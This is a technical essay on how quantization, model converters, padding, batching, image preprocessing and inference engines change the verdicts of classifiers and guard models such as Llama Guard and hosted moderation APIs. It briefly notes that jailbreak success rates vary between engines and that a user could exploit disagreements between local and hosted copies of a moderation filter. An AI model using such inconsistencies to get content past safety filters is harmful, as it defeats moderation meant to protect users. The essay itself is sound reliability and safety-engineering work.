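Studies of other language models that make decisions do count how many decisions change. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answer, and judges, which choose between two answers. When one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, ran in 4 bits, 6.37% of its decisions changed. Of those, 96 went from wrong to right and 94 from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points.

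The study treats quantization as random noise added to the margin, the gap between two answers' scores. If σ is the typical size of the noise and *m* is the margin, the chance of a flip depends on *z* = |*m*|/σ. With normally distributed noise, the chance is 50% at *z* = 0, 16% at *z* = 1 and 2.3% at *z* = 2. In each of 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of flips had a *z* below 2. A guard model's margin would be the gap between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", but the study does not test guard models and limits this result to reward models that give a single score.

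Changing the software that runs a model can alter its choices as often as reducing its precision. *Chinese Decision* (2026) used 307,900 decisions to test models that choose from a list of possible answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the bf16 weights from Transformers to GGUF, a file format common on personal computers, changed the top choice in 0.83% of cases. Converting the GGUF copy to 8 bits changed it in another 0.83%. If a guard model behaved the same way, local and hosted copies running in different programs would disagree on about 8 of every 1,000 messages, even with the same weights in the same number format.

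*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested chat models in six inference engines with requests designed to make them break their rules. The success rate of these attacks on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted them consistently in all six. Small numerical differences can grow over a long answer, so this range doesn't reliably predict how much results would vary for a guard model that gives its verdict in its first token.

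Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a self-published set of experiments on chat models, found safety differences of 4 to 25 points between serving programs. It attributes them to a mismatch between the chat template stored in GGUF files and the one in Hugging Face's tokenizer, rather than to the computation. The report is weaker evidence than the other studies, but the explanation fits Llama Guard's dependence on its template.

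### Two unexplained reports from users

Two users on Hugging Face's forums describe copies of Llama Guard that disagreed. One of them, Baharababah, compared the original Llama Guard 3-1B with two quantized GGUF copies in *Llama Guard 1B Model Predictions After Quantization*. The original called some inputs safe and others unsafe. The quantized copies called everything unsafe with the original tokenizer and everything safe with their own.

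The post does not give the number of messages, the prompts or the files used. The choice of files matters because one of the two copies, legraphista's *Llama Guard 3 1B IMat GGUF*, comes in many sizes, from about 1 to 8 bits per weight. Baharababah asked whether GGUF's handling of tokens could be responsible, but nobody replied, and the thread established no cause. Changing the tokenizer reversed every verdict, which suggests a fault in preprocessing, though a badly damaged model could also give the same answer to everything.

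The second user, who ran the 11B vision model, reports in *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision* that certain images came back "unsafe" from Transformers on a local machine but always "safe" from Text Generation Inference (TGI), Hugging Face's serving software. Unlike Meta's template, the prompt posted for TGI lacks the tags around the category list and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it starts with a marker that Meta used for the first Llama Guard. The user got the same result with the Transformers template in TGI, so the prompt may not be the whole explanation.

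One person who had read the code replied with a guess that TGI lacked special support for this model and might be treating it as text-only. If so, the model would have classified the text without the image. The thread did not confirm this. Someone could have tested it by sending TGI the same text with a harmful image and then with a blank one. Identical token probabilities would mean that the image was not reaching the model.

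## One model converted for phones and servers by four tools

Meta and Red Hat AI published no flip rates for their quantized guard models. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) reports how many decisions changed for five other public models, none of which is a safety classifier. Four of them (ResNet 50, DeiT tiny, MobileNetV3 Large and EfficientNet B0) sort images into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds, and the fifth, DistilBERT, labels sentences as positive or negative.

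### The set-up

Developers often train a model in PyTorch and then convert it for the software that will run it. Rane tested ExecuTorch and LiteRT, which are common on phones, and ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, which are common on servers. The reference deployment was PyTorch on an ordinary processor in fp32, with one input at a time. Rane ran every copy on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences, and counted a flip whenever a copy's most probable class differed from the reference's.

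Every copy received the same preprocessed inputs, so no flip could come from decoding, resizing or tokenization. Rane also checked that the measurement itself didn't cause flips. Repeating the reference run gave bit-identical outputs, and using batches of 32, a single thread, a newer version of PyTorch or a GPU changed no decisions.

Before the main runs, Rane preregistered three claims and the thresholds for judging them. The experiment used no phones. ExecuTorch and LiteRT ran their kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic) for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, as a stand-in for the ARM processors in phones.

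### How a converter produces an INT8 model

An INT8 model replaces each number *x* with an integer *q*. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* gives the relation between them, where the zero point is the integer that stands for 0:

$$x \approx \text{scale} \times (q - \text{zero point}), \qquad \text{scale} = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

The converter can read the range of the weights from the model file, but the range of the activations, the intermediate values the model computes, depends on the input. In static quantization, the converter runs the model on a calibration sample and records the range of each activation. AMD's *Vitis AI Quantizer for ONNX* explains that the converter then writes the resulting settings into the model as constants, which the model uses for all later inputs.

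Suppose that in one calibration sample a layer's activations run from 0 to 5.10. With integers from 0 to 255 and a zero point of 0, the scale is 0.02. A second sample contains an unusual image that pushes the maximum to 7.65, so the scale is 0.03. The two models now treat the same activations differently:

| Activation | Scale 0.02 | Scale 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.10** | stored as 55, read back as 1.10 | stored as 37, read back as 1.11 |
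| **6.00** | cut off at 255, read back as 5.10 | stored as 200, read back as 6.00 |

Both models come from the same weights and recipe, but they compute different functions. Small errors in a layer then pass through dozens of later layers.

Rounding also happens when the model runs. The processor multiplies the integers and adds the products exactly, then rescales each total to 8 bits for the next layer, and kernels can round differently when they rescale. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured the effect by running one INT8 file of ResNet 50, with fixed scales, on several machines. An ARM-based Raspberry Pi and an x86 PC chose the same class for only 958 of 1,000 images. Two different ARM boards using the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000, as did every pair Shin tested in fp32. Rane's INT8 flip rates might therefore be higher or lower on a real phone.

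Some phone chips ignore the quantization scales in the model file. When Shin ran an INT8 model on Qualcomm's Hexagon processor, accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% for this reason, although the model compiled and ran without an error message. Qualcomm's own quantization tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%.

### What changed and what didn't

All 34 strict fp32 conversions reproduced every decision. No decisions flipped in 7,854 images, so the true flip rate for each image conversion is probably below 0.04%. The limit for the sentiment model is higher, at 0.15%, because it had fewer test inputs.

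TensorRT's default setting allows TF32, which keeps only about three decimal digits of each number before multiplying, rather than requiring strict fp32. This flipped 9 of the 7,854 decisions for MobileNetV3, 5 for DeiT, 3 for EfficientNet and 1 for ResNet 50. Few decisions changed, but a team that exports a model in fp32 and accepts the defaults could spend a long time looking for the cause.

INT8 had a much larger effect. In the results for ResNet 50 and DeiT, the last column compares two copies that Rane built with the same recipe from separate calibration samples of 256 images:

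| Model and converter | Decisions flipped | Change in accuracy, points | Disagreement between two calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet 50, ONNX Runtime** | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| **ResNet 50, ExecuTorch** | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
| **ResNet 50, LiteRT** | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| **ResNet 50, TensorRT** | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |
| **DeiT, LiteRT** | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| **DeiT, ONNX Runtime** | 9.73% | −0.80 | 11.18% |

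Rane called accuracy equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the change lay within one point of zero. Four of these copies met that standard, and each flipped more than 2.4% of decisions. This supported the first preregistered claim, that at least half of such copies would flip more than 1%. ONNX Runtime's copy of DeiT narrowly failed the standard because its interval reached −1.31 points. A team that compared only the two accuracy figures, with a tolerance of one point, would have accepted this copy even though nearly a tenth of its decisions had changed.

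Copies calibrated on different samples disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the original model. A team that loses its INT8 file and rebuilds it from a new sample should therefore expect a noticeably different copy. Because of this variation, and because Rane had only two samples for each recipe, any single figure in the table is a rough guide.

INT8 conversion lowered the accuracy of both networks designed for phones. MobileNetV3 lost 2.57 to 55.35 percentage points, depending on the converter, and EfficientNet lost 9.33 to 84.25. After conversion with TensorRT, 98.13% of EfficientNet's decisions changed. An ordinary accuracy check would catch all of these failures.

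The sentiment model is the closest of the five to a text safety classifier, because it reads text and has two classes. The recommended recipe for such models is dynamic quantization, which computes activation ranges for each input and needs no calibration sample. It flipped 0.26% of decisions with ExecuTorch, 0.67% with LiteRT and 1.75% with ONNX Runtime. ONNX Runtime's static recipe did more damage, flipping 47.16% of decisions and lowering accuracy by 38.49 points.

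### Margins and the 200 probes

In one of Rane's examples, the reference gave an image a slightly higher probability of being a golden retriever (0.14) than a cocker spaniel (0.12). LiteRT's INT8 copy reversed the order, with 0.16 for cocker spaniel and 0.12 for golden retriever.

The second preregistered claim was that low margins would predict flips for every main image recipe. Rane measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped image had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A value of 0.5 means margins predict flips no better than chance, and the claim required at least 0.85. The claim failed because AUROC fell as low as 0.68 on MobileNetV3 and 0.63 on EfficientNet, although it ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 on ResNet 50 and from 0.92 to 0.96 on DeiT.

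A related prediction, that any two converters would flip the same images at least three times as often as chance, failed on the same two networks because a copy that changes most decisions also changes confident ones. The pattern was strong where accuracy held up. On DeiT, 84% of LiteRT's flips were among the 10% of images with the lowest margins. Low margins show where a working conversion is likely to flip decisions, but they are of little use for predicting flips in a broken one. This also limits the margin certificate in the next section.

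Rane used the pattern to build a test that takes little compute. Before converting anything, Rane took the 200 inputs on which the reference had the smallest margins from a separate pool of 2,000 training inputs. The test raises an alarm if a converted copy flips any decision on this probe set. It caught all 40 image deployments and all 6 text deployments that flipped at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set. It raised no alarm on the 35 fp32 conversions with no flips, which Rane calls unsurprising because a copy that changes nothing on 7,854 images is unlikely to change anything on 200 others.

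Two hundred random probes caught 95% of the image deployments and 67% of the text ones. They did fairly well because most of the INT8 copies flipped several percent of decisions, so any 200 inputs usually included a flipped one. Low-margin probes have a greater advantage when the changes are subtle. If a copy flips 0.5% of inputs, a random set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Ranking the image deployments from least to most changed using the low-margin probes also gave almost the same order as the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.988, against 0.958 for random probes.

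LiteRT's INT8 copy of ResNet 50 flipped 51 of the 200 probes, or about 26%, but only 2.42% of the test images, so the flip rate on the probes can't be used as an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. A safety classifier would also need its own probes. If it flags messages at a score of 0.90, the useful probes are those that score close to 0.90, not those where "safe" and "unsafe" are nearly tied.

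### Does a flip matter if accuracy stays the same?

ONNX Runtime's copy of ResNet 50 was almost as accurate as the reference because it corrected 102 of the reference's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Its flip rate corresponds to 320 images, so the other 104 flips replaced one wrong class with another.

A team that will use only one copy, and for which all errors are equally harmful, can reasonably argue that these flips do no harm. The two copies are right almost equally often, so the accuracy figures give the team no reason to prefer the original. Most of the flipped images were also ones that the reference had classified by only a narrow margin.

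The argument is much weaker when both copies are in use. Someone who can choose between them, such as a user who tries the app after the website rejects a post, can exploit all the reference's errors plus the 114 that only the INT8 copy makes. An auditor who used the INT8 copy to check the reference's records would find 320 mismatches, and an unchanged average would not help a user whose harmless post is among the new errors. Shin raises a similar concern about cars, where two computers may check each other's results on the assumption that they will agree.

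Accuracy also depends only on which class comes first, so it can miss changes that move a score across a deployment's threshold.

The format of the score can cause a bigger error. Rane warns that LiteRT's static INT8 models return an integer, which the application has to convert using the scale and zero point. With a scale of 1/256 and a zero point of −128, for example, a score of 0.90 comes back as 102. An application that compares the raw integer with a threshold of 0.90 would flag every score above about 0.50, because those scores come back as 1 or higher.

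### Differences in decoding and resizing

Rane used identical inputs, which isolates the effect of conversion, but real deployments usually prepare their own images. Shin found that resizing and cropping images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the 0.12 points lost to quantization.

The differences can begin when the file is opened. A JPEG stores an image as wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. *SysNoise* (2023) explains that some libraries use a faster, approximate calculation for this, so the same file can produce slightly different pixels. Many hardware decoders also convert the image to a video colour format before converting it to the red, green and blue values that most models expect.

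*SysNoise* tested models with different decoders and resizing methods from those used in training. For ResNet-50, changing the decoder lowered accuracy by 0.98 points. When the resizing method changed, the drop was 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. The smallest model, designed for microcontrollers, lost up to 9.31 points when the resizing method changed. The share of decisions that changed is at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

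In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues ran one image classifier on real phones of five models, using the same JPEG files. On 0.64% of the images, at least one phone gave a correct answer and another an incorrect one. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but differed from the other three, and hashes of the decoded images showed that these two had produced different pixels from the rest. When the team switched to PNG files, which decode to exact pixel values, the disagreement disappeared.

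Compression had a larger effect. Cidon and colleagues saved the same photographs as JPEGs at three quality levels. Accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photographs got a correct answer at one level and an incorrect one at another. An app that checks the original photo on the phone and a compressed copy on the server would create this kind of difference between its local and hosted results.

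Image libraries can resize differently even when their methods have the same name. In another *SysNoise* test, a ResNet-50 trained on images resized with the "bilinear" method of Pillow, a Python image library, scored 76.6% when the test images were resized the same way and 75.3% when they were resized with OpenCV's "bilinear". *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) traces such differences to antialiasing, the blurring of an image before shrinking it so that fine detail doesn't turn into false patterns. Pillow widened its blur for larger reductions, but PyTorch, TensorFlow and OpenCV did not by default.

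For example, a row of eight pixels might be black except for the fourth, which is white. A bilinear method without antialiasing that shrinks the row to two pixels computes the first new pixel from only the second and third old ones, so the white pixel is lost. Averaging the first four pixels would produce dark grey instead. Thin lettering in a picture could disappear in the same way.

Parmar and colleagues measured the difference with FID, a score for how far apart two sets of images are, based on features extracted by a neural network. Identical sets score 0. When they shrank the same photographs of faces with Pillow and with PyTorch, the two sets scored 4.36. Computer-generated faces scored only 2.98 against the real ones when they resized both sets with Pillow.

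*Resize*, a page in the documentation for PyTorch's image library torchvision, warns that the difference "may lead to significant differences in the performance of a network" and recommends training and serving a model with the same type of input. The page also announced that antialiasing would become the default in version 0.17, so the same line of code can produce different pixels on two servers running different versions.

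The number of resizing steps also matters. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255, either directly or in two to five steps. With common libraries, the number of steps changed some of a classifier's answers. A batch job that reads stored, reduced images may therefore give different answers from a live service that reads the originals.

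The evidence most relevant to safety classifiers comes from tools that detect AI-generated images. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detector's AUROC on images from the generator BigGAN was 0.911 when images were resized to 512 pixels, but 0.528, barely better than guessing, at their original size. AUROC here is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random real image.

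A low-margin probe set can detect these faults only if it consists of original image files. In Rane's test, the copies received image data that had already been decoded and resized, so a phone with an unusual JPEG decoder would have passed. To test the decoder and resizing code too, a team has to send each file through the deployment's whole pipeline.

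## The same text classifier under different batches, padding and number formats

A server running a text classifier has to pack messages of different lengths into one batch to process them together. Kasa and colleagues at Amazon measured how this packing and the arithmetic that follows it change individual predictions.

### The experiment

The team trained 180 classifiers from random weights on five public datasets: three of film reviews, one of news articles and one of short messages labelled by emotion. None is a production safety classifier. The team also added a few fine-tuned public models as a check. It dropped 22 classifiers that did little better than guessing.

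The classifiers use four designs, two based on BERT and two on GPT-2. The standard BERT design gives each class a score, and the other fills in a hidden label word. One GPT-2 design predicts the label as the next token, much as Llama Guard does. The other, which the paper calls fully generative, calculates the probability of the whole text under each label and picks the label with the highest probability.

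The reference deployment ran in fp32 on a GPU and padded every text to the same length. Each main comparison changed one setting and kept the model and the text the same. Repeating a run with identical settings gave bit-identical outputs, so any difference came from the changed setting.

The paper calls changes to the network's input, including the position of each token, structural, and changes to the arithmetic alone numerical. Padded length was the only structural setting in the main experiment. A move from GPU to CPU, which changes the hardware and the number format together, is included here for comparison:

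| Setting changed | Labels changed, average | Labels changed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Padded length** | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| **fp32 to bf16** | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| **fp32 on a GPU to INT8 on a CPU** | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| **Batch size** | 0.02% | 5.2% |

### How padding changes the input

A batch is a rectangular grid with one message per row, so the software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. Developers usually pad inputs to BERT models on the right. GPT-2 models predict what follows the last token, so developers often pad their inputs on the left to make every message end in the same column.

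The model ignores the padding tokens themselves. However, GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and the software may take that position from the token's column. Suppose the message is "he ate cake", with one token per word:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Padded to 3** | he | ate | cake | | |
| **Padded to 5** | padding | padding | he | ate | cake |

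The word "ate" is at position 1 in the first row and position 3 in the second. If the first number in the word's vector is 0.70, and the first numbers in the vectors for positions 1 and 3 are 0.10 and −0.20, the network receives a sum of 0.80 in the first row and 0.50 in the second. With right padding, the words would stay at positions 0, 1 and 2 however long the padded row was.

Padding changed labels only in the two GPT-2 designs, where about 20% of labels changed. The BERT designs had no changes in 176,778 comparisons. In fine-tuned copies of the public GPT-2 model, an average of 40% of labels changed, more than in the GPT-2 models trained from scratch.

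A phone that classifies one message at a time needs no padding, while a batch job may pad each message to the length of the longest one in its batch. Two deployments of a GPT-2 classifier could therefore disagree often, even in fp32. Kasa and colleagues compared padding to the longest text in the batch with padding to a fixed maximum, and found that 19 of 192 GPT-2 labels differed at a batch size of 8 but only 3 differed at a batch size of 256. A large batch usually contains a text close to the maximum length, so the two methods pad to similar lengths.

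Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which depend only on the distance between tokens, and padding doesn't change that distance. Left padding changed no labels in 29,463 comparisons on a Qwen3 model with rotary embeddings. Llama models also use rotary embeddings, so Llama Guard should be safe from this particular effect.

A related bug can still affect a guard model. If a script reads the score from the last column when the message is padded on the right, it gets a prediction made after a padding token. When Kasa and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind, between 3 and all 64 of the 64 labels changed, depending on the model and the mistake.

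### Why other requests affect the arithmetic

Splitting a sum among several processor cores can change the total because it changes which numbers the computer adds together first. As in the earlier bf16 example, small numbers that would be lost to rounding if added to a large number one at a time can affect the total if the computer adds them to each other first.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains when a GPU divides a sum in this way. A large batch keeps every core busy calculating whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several of them. The same batch always gives the same result, but customers of a hosted service can't see how many other requests are arriving, so the output seems to them to vary at random.

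Horace He, who wrote the article with the lab, sent one prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there.

A classifier that runs once and returns a score doesn't generate text, over which a small difference could grow. In fp32, changing the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than 0.00001. In bf16, one probability moved by 56.7 percentage points. Flips in bf16 were concentrated among close decisions, with a rate of 30.6% where the two leading classes were less than 0.01 apart and 0.18% where they were at least 0.25 apart. The 56.7-point change was in the second group, so a wide margin does not limit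 how far a score can move.

Fully generative classifiers are more exposed to small numerical errors because they add up a log-probability for every token. If each log-probability is off by 0.002, a text of 250 tokens could shift a class's total by 0.5 and the gap between two classes by 1.0. Kasa and colleagues cut the same 256 film reviews to different lengths and compared batch sizes of 1 and 32 in bf16. Changing the batch size flipped 2 labels at 32 tokens and 7 at 256. Llama Guard's verdict comes from a single position, so its errors don't accumulate this way.

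### INT8 scales and the move to a CPU

In floating point, the content of the other messages in a batch does not affect a message's score as long as the shape of the batch stays the same. With some forms of dynamic INT8 quantization, it can change the score, because they calculate one scale from the largest activation in the whole batch.

In the earlier example, a scale of 0.1 turned 0.34 into 0.3. With integers up to 127, that scale corresponds to a largest activation of 12.7. If another user's message raises the largest activation to 25.4, the scale rises to 0.2 and 0.34 becomes 0.4, even though the first message has not changed.

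When Kasa and colleagues changed only the other texts in a batch, 2.1% of the labels from a fully generative GPT-2 classifier changed at a batch size of 8 and 3.7% at 256. BERT labels hardly changed. The team also ran a BERT sentiment classifier on two Android phones. With dynamic INT8, replacing the seven other texts in the batch changed all 64 test scores, but by less than 0.005 on the phones' main processors, and no label changed.

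A company that copies a server model to cheaper machines often changes the hardware and the number format together. Moving from fp32 on a GPU to INT8 on a CPU changed about 0.3% of labels for the standard BERT design and about 2% for the two designs that predict a label word. For fully generative GPT-2, it changed 5.6% of labels on average and 39% for the worst model. In a smaller test, changing only the hardware flipped none of 256 labels, so quantization was probably the main cause. Rane's strict fp32 conversions also preserved every decision.

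### How far a score can move without a flip

Kasa and colleagues prove a condition, called a margin certificate, under which a label cannot change. It uses the total variation distance (TV) between the class probabilities in the two deployments, *p* and *p′*:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

No class can gain or lose more than the TV. In the worst case, the leading class loses that amount and its closest rival gains it, which narrows the gap between them by twice the TV. The label therefore can't change if the margin *m*, the gap between the two classes in the reference deployment, is larger than that:

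$$m > 2\,\mathrm{TV}$$

A safety classifier with a threshold needs a different condition. Let *s* be its score in the reference deployment, *s′* its score in the other deployment and *t* the threshold. A flip requires the score to cross the threshold, so the verdict is the same whenever the score is farther from the threshold than it moved:

$$|s - t| > |s' - s|$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and a message scores 0.91 on the hosted copy but 0.88 locally. The hosted copy flags the message and the local copy does not, because the hosted score is only 0.01 above the threshold and the local score is 0.03 lower.

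The original certificate would not have detected this flip. With two classes, the message has a margin of 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, far more than twice the TV (2 × 0.03 = 0.06). The certificate correctly guarantees that "unsafe" remains the more probable class, but the verdict depends on whether the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.90. For a classifier with seven categories, like those of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the threshold condition has to hold separately for each category.

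Kasa and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the reference scores and counted how many decisions changed in other deployments. A different padding policy changed 18.5% of threshold decisions, and switching from fp32 to bf16 changed 3.1%. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 changed about 3 in 799,620. When padding or precision changed, threshold decisions generally changed more often than labels, but not in every model. In one bf16 test of 1,274 texts, 44 labels changed, compared with 21 decisions at a threshold of 0.80.

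Both conditions are easy to check after running the two deployments but harder to use in advance, because a team needs to know the most a score could move. The largest movement in a test sample is only an estimate of that limit. In a badly converted model, such as the INT8 copies of EfficientNet that Rane tested, scores may move so far that the certificate covers almost nothing.

The same problem explains why structural changes such as padding can reverse confident verdicts. Kasa and colleagues examined predictions whose top two logits differed by at least 4, which in a two-class model means a probability of about 98% or more for the predicted class. Switching to bf16 and moving to INT8 on a CPU flipped none of these predictions in 3.65 million comparisons, but padding flipped 51 of 46,006 two-class decisions and 312 of 74,745 decisions with more classes.

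The certificate still holds in these cases, but a different input to the network could change the score by a large amount. A guard model might score a long message at 0.99 because of a threat in its last sentence. If another deployment cuts off that sentence, the score could fall to 0.01. Rechecking only the scores near the threshold would miss this flip.

### What the remedies cost

Each remedy that Kasa and colleagues tested addresses one cause. The padding effect disappears if the software numbers only the real words, so that "he ate cake" has positions 0, 1 and 2 however much padding is added. With models trained and served under this rule, no labels changed in 25,986 comparisons. When the team restored the old numbering, 5,769 labels changed, which showed that the test could detect the fault. The two rules differed in average accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. The new rule also let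 the team pad each batch only to the length of its longest text, so its setup processed about 2 to 2.5 times as many texts per second.

The model has to be trained with the same rule, which is a problem for a team that only downloads the weights. Changing the rule after training lowered accuracy by up to 9.88 points. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, the change reduced the flips to 1 in 29,463, but 5 of the 15 models began giving every text the same label. Two copies of such a model would always agree but be useless, so a parity test also needs to check accuracy.

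Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. With these kernels, He's 1,000 requests returned 1,000 identical answers. In a speed test, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. In Kasa and colleagues' test, the kernels made outputs bit-identical across batch sizes for all 64 texts, in both fp32 and bf16. They added little delay for single texts, but the delay for large batches was 1.3 to 1.5 times the standard.

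Both deployments need the batch-invariant kernels, because standard and batch-invariant kernels gave different scores even at the same batch size. For the fully generative model in bf16, 2 of 64 labels differed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a common serving program, adopted the method.

A hosted copy may also run across several GPUs while the local copy uses one, which again changes the order of additions. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, batch-invariant kernels do not solve this problem. Results may differ between GPU generations too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the GPU version can significantly alter a language model's answers.

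For INT8, fixing the activation scale in advance stops the content of other messages in the batch from affecting a message's score. When Kasa and colleagues changed the other texts but kept the shape of the batch, the scores stayed bit-identical on the server and on both phones. The local and hosted copies should use the same quantized file, because Rane found that copies calibrated on different samples disagree.

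The last remedy is to accept some numerical differences and recheck the closest decisions in the reference deployment. Kasa and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 classifier that ran in bf16 with batches of 32. Their reference ran in fp32 on one text at a time. Rechecking the 22.5% of texts with the smallest margins caught all 44 label flips. For decisions at a threshold of 0.80, they rechecked the 4.0% of texts closest to it and caught 18 of 21 flips.

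A safety team might not accept missing 3 of 21 flips and could recheck a wider range of scores, though it would then have to recheck more texts. The cutoffs came from a separate set of 547 texts, which contained too few flips to set them reliably. On a phone, rechecking may mean sending the message to a server, which defeats one purpose of a local copy.

### Guard models that generate their verdict

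Language-model software adds further differences because it controls both the prompt and the choice of tokens. *The Silent Hyperparameter* compared inference engines on ordinary benchmarks as well as on attack success rates. It kept the weights, prompts and graphics card the same, used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. The two deployments gave different answers to 27.4% of the problems.

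Hidden defaults in Ollama caused much of the gap. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt even when the researchers had already applied the chat template and told Ollama to use the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

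The researchers did not test guard models, but the extra marker is a structural change before the first word of the answer, so it could affect even a confident one-word verdict.

The repetition penalty could also be a problem for Llama Guard, whose instructions contain the words "safe" and "unsafe". In one common form, it divides a repeated token's positive logit by 1.1. If "unsafe" has a logit of 22 and "safe" has 21, the model answers "unsafe". But if only "unsafe" is the same token in the prompt and the answer, the software penalizes only that word, its logit falls to 20, and the verdict becomes "safe".

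Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults. One came from prefix caching, which reuses the computation for the opening part of a prompt. Caching is useful for guard models because their long policy text is the same in every request, but it changes how the software groups the additions. Turning it off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on a science test by 3.5 points, although other settings showed almost no effect.

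Quantization can make generated answers depend on the order of a batch job. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, gave 520 harmful requests to small chat models in batches of 8, once in the original order and once shuffled. They used keywords to label each answer as a refusal or not. For SmolLM2-1.7B, shuffling changed 1 label in 16-bit floating point and 35 with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method. Those 35 changes raised the total number of refusals by only 5, because 15 answers were refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order. For Gemma-3-1B, shuffling changed 7 labels in 16 bits and 50 in 8 bits.

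Abbas and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", though it did not test guard verdicts. Six models chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 500 questions, based on the probability of each answer. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of choices in 8 bits and at most 0.6% in 16 bits. In two models, rearranging changed more choices than quantization. Padding alone changed 2.2% to 5.6% of 8-bit choices in the three models tested.

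A scale shared by the whole batch does not explain all of this. LLM.int8() normally checks the whole batch for unusually large activations and keeps them in 16 bits. When Abbas and colleagues turned this step off, each row of activations had its own scale, but the effect remained in five of the six models. It disappeared when they stopped rounding the activations to 8 bits.

This is probably because rounding enlarges the small differences that batch shape produces. With a scale of 0.1, for example, 0.3499 rounds to 0.3 and 0.3501 rounds to 0.4. A fixed INT8 scale may therefore not be enough to keep results identical when padded lengths vary. Kasa and colleagues got identical results only with the shape held constant.

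Reordering the batch changed at most 0.4% of choices under NF4, a 4-bit method that rounds only the weights. If guard models behave the same way, Red Hat AI's 8-bit copy of Llama Guard 4, which rounds both its weights and its inputs to 8 bits, would be more sensitive to batching than the 4-bit copy, which keeps its inputs at 16 bits. For tests of LLM.int8() models, Abbas and colleagues recommend running one item at a time, or at least using the same batches and padding for every copy.

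## Hosted moderation services whose model can change

The researchers who ran the conversion and batching experiments controlled both copies they compared. A customer of a hosted moderation service controls neither the weights nor the preprocessing, and the operator can replace either. A local filter tuned last year to match the service may now match a model the service no longer runs.

### OpenAI's alias and the snapshot behind it

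The code examples in OpenAI's moderation guide request "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that OpenAI can point at a new model without any change to the customer's code. The model's reference page, OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, lists a single snapshot, or fixed, dated version, called omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Developers can request it to keep the model's behaviour consistent.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) criticizes OpenAI for offering one alias behind which the model may change. The criticism is right about the alias but omits the dated snapshot that OpenAI also offers. There is also no sign that the model has changed. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2, still describes the September 2024 snapshot as the Moderation API's model. If the same input received different scores between those dates, a new model is therefore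 not the most likely cause. The snapshot fixes the model version, but OpenAI does not promise a fixed number format or batch size, and a change in either can alter a score.

A snapshot also lasts only as long as its operator keeps it running. The previous generation's two aliases, "text-moderation-latest" and "text-moderation-stable", both pointed to text-moderation-007, which OpenAI has since deprecated.

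For each input, the endpoint returns an overall flag, a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories, a score from 0 to 1 for each category, and the input types (text or image) behind each score. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* shows a sample response for the text "I want to kill them!" and a picture of a crowd. The service flags violence (0.99) and threatening harassment (0.63), but not ordinary harassment (0.30).

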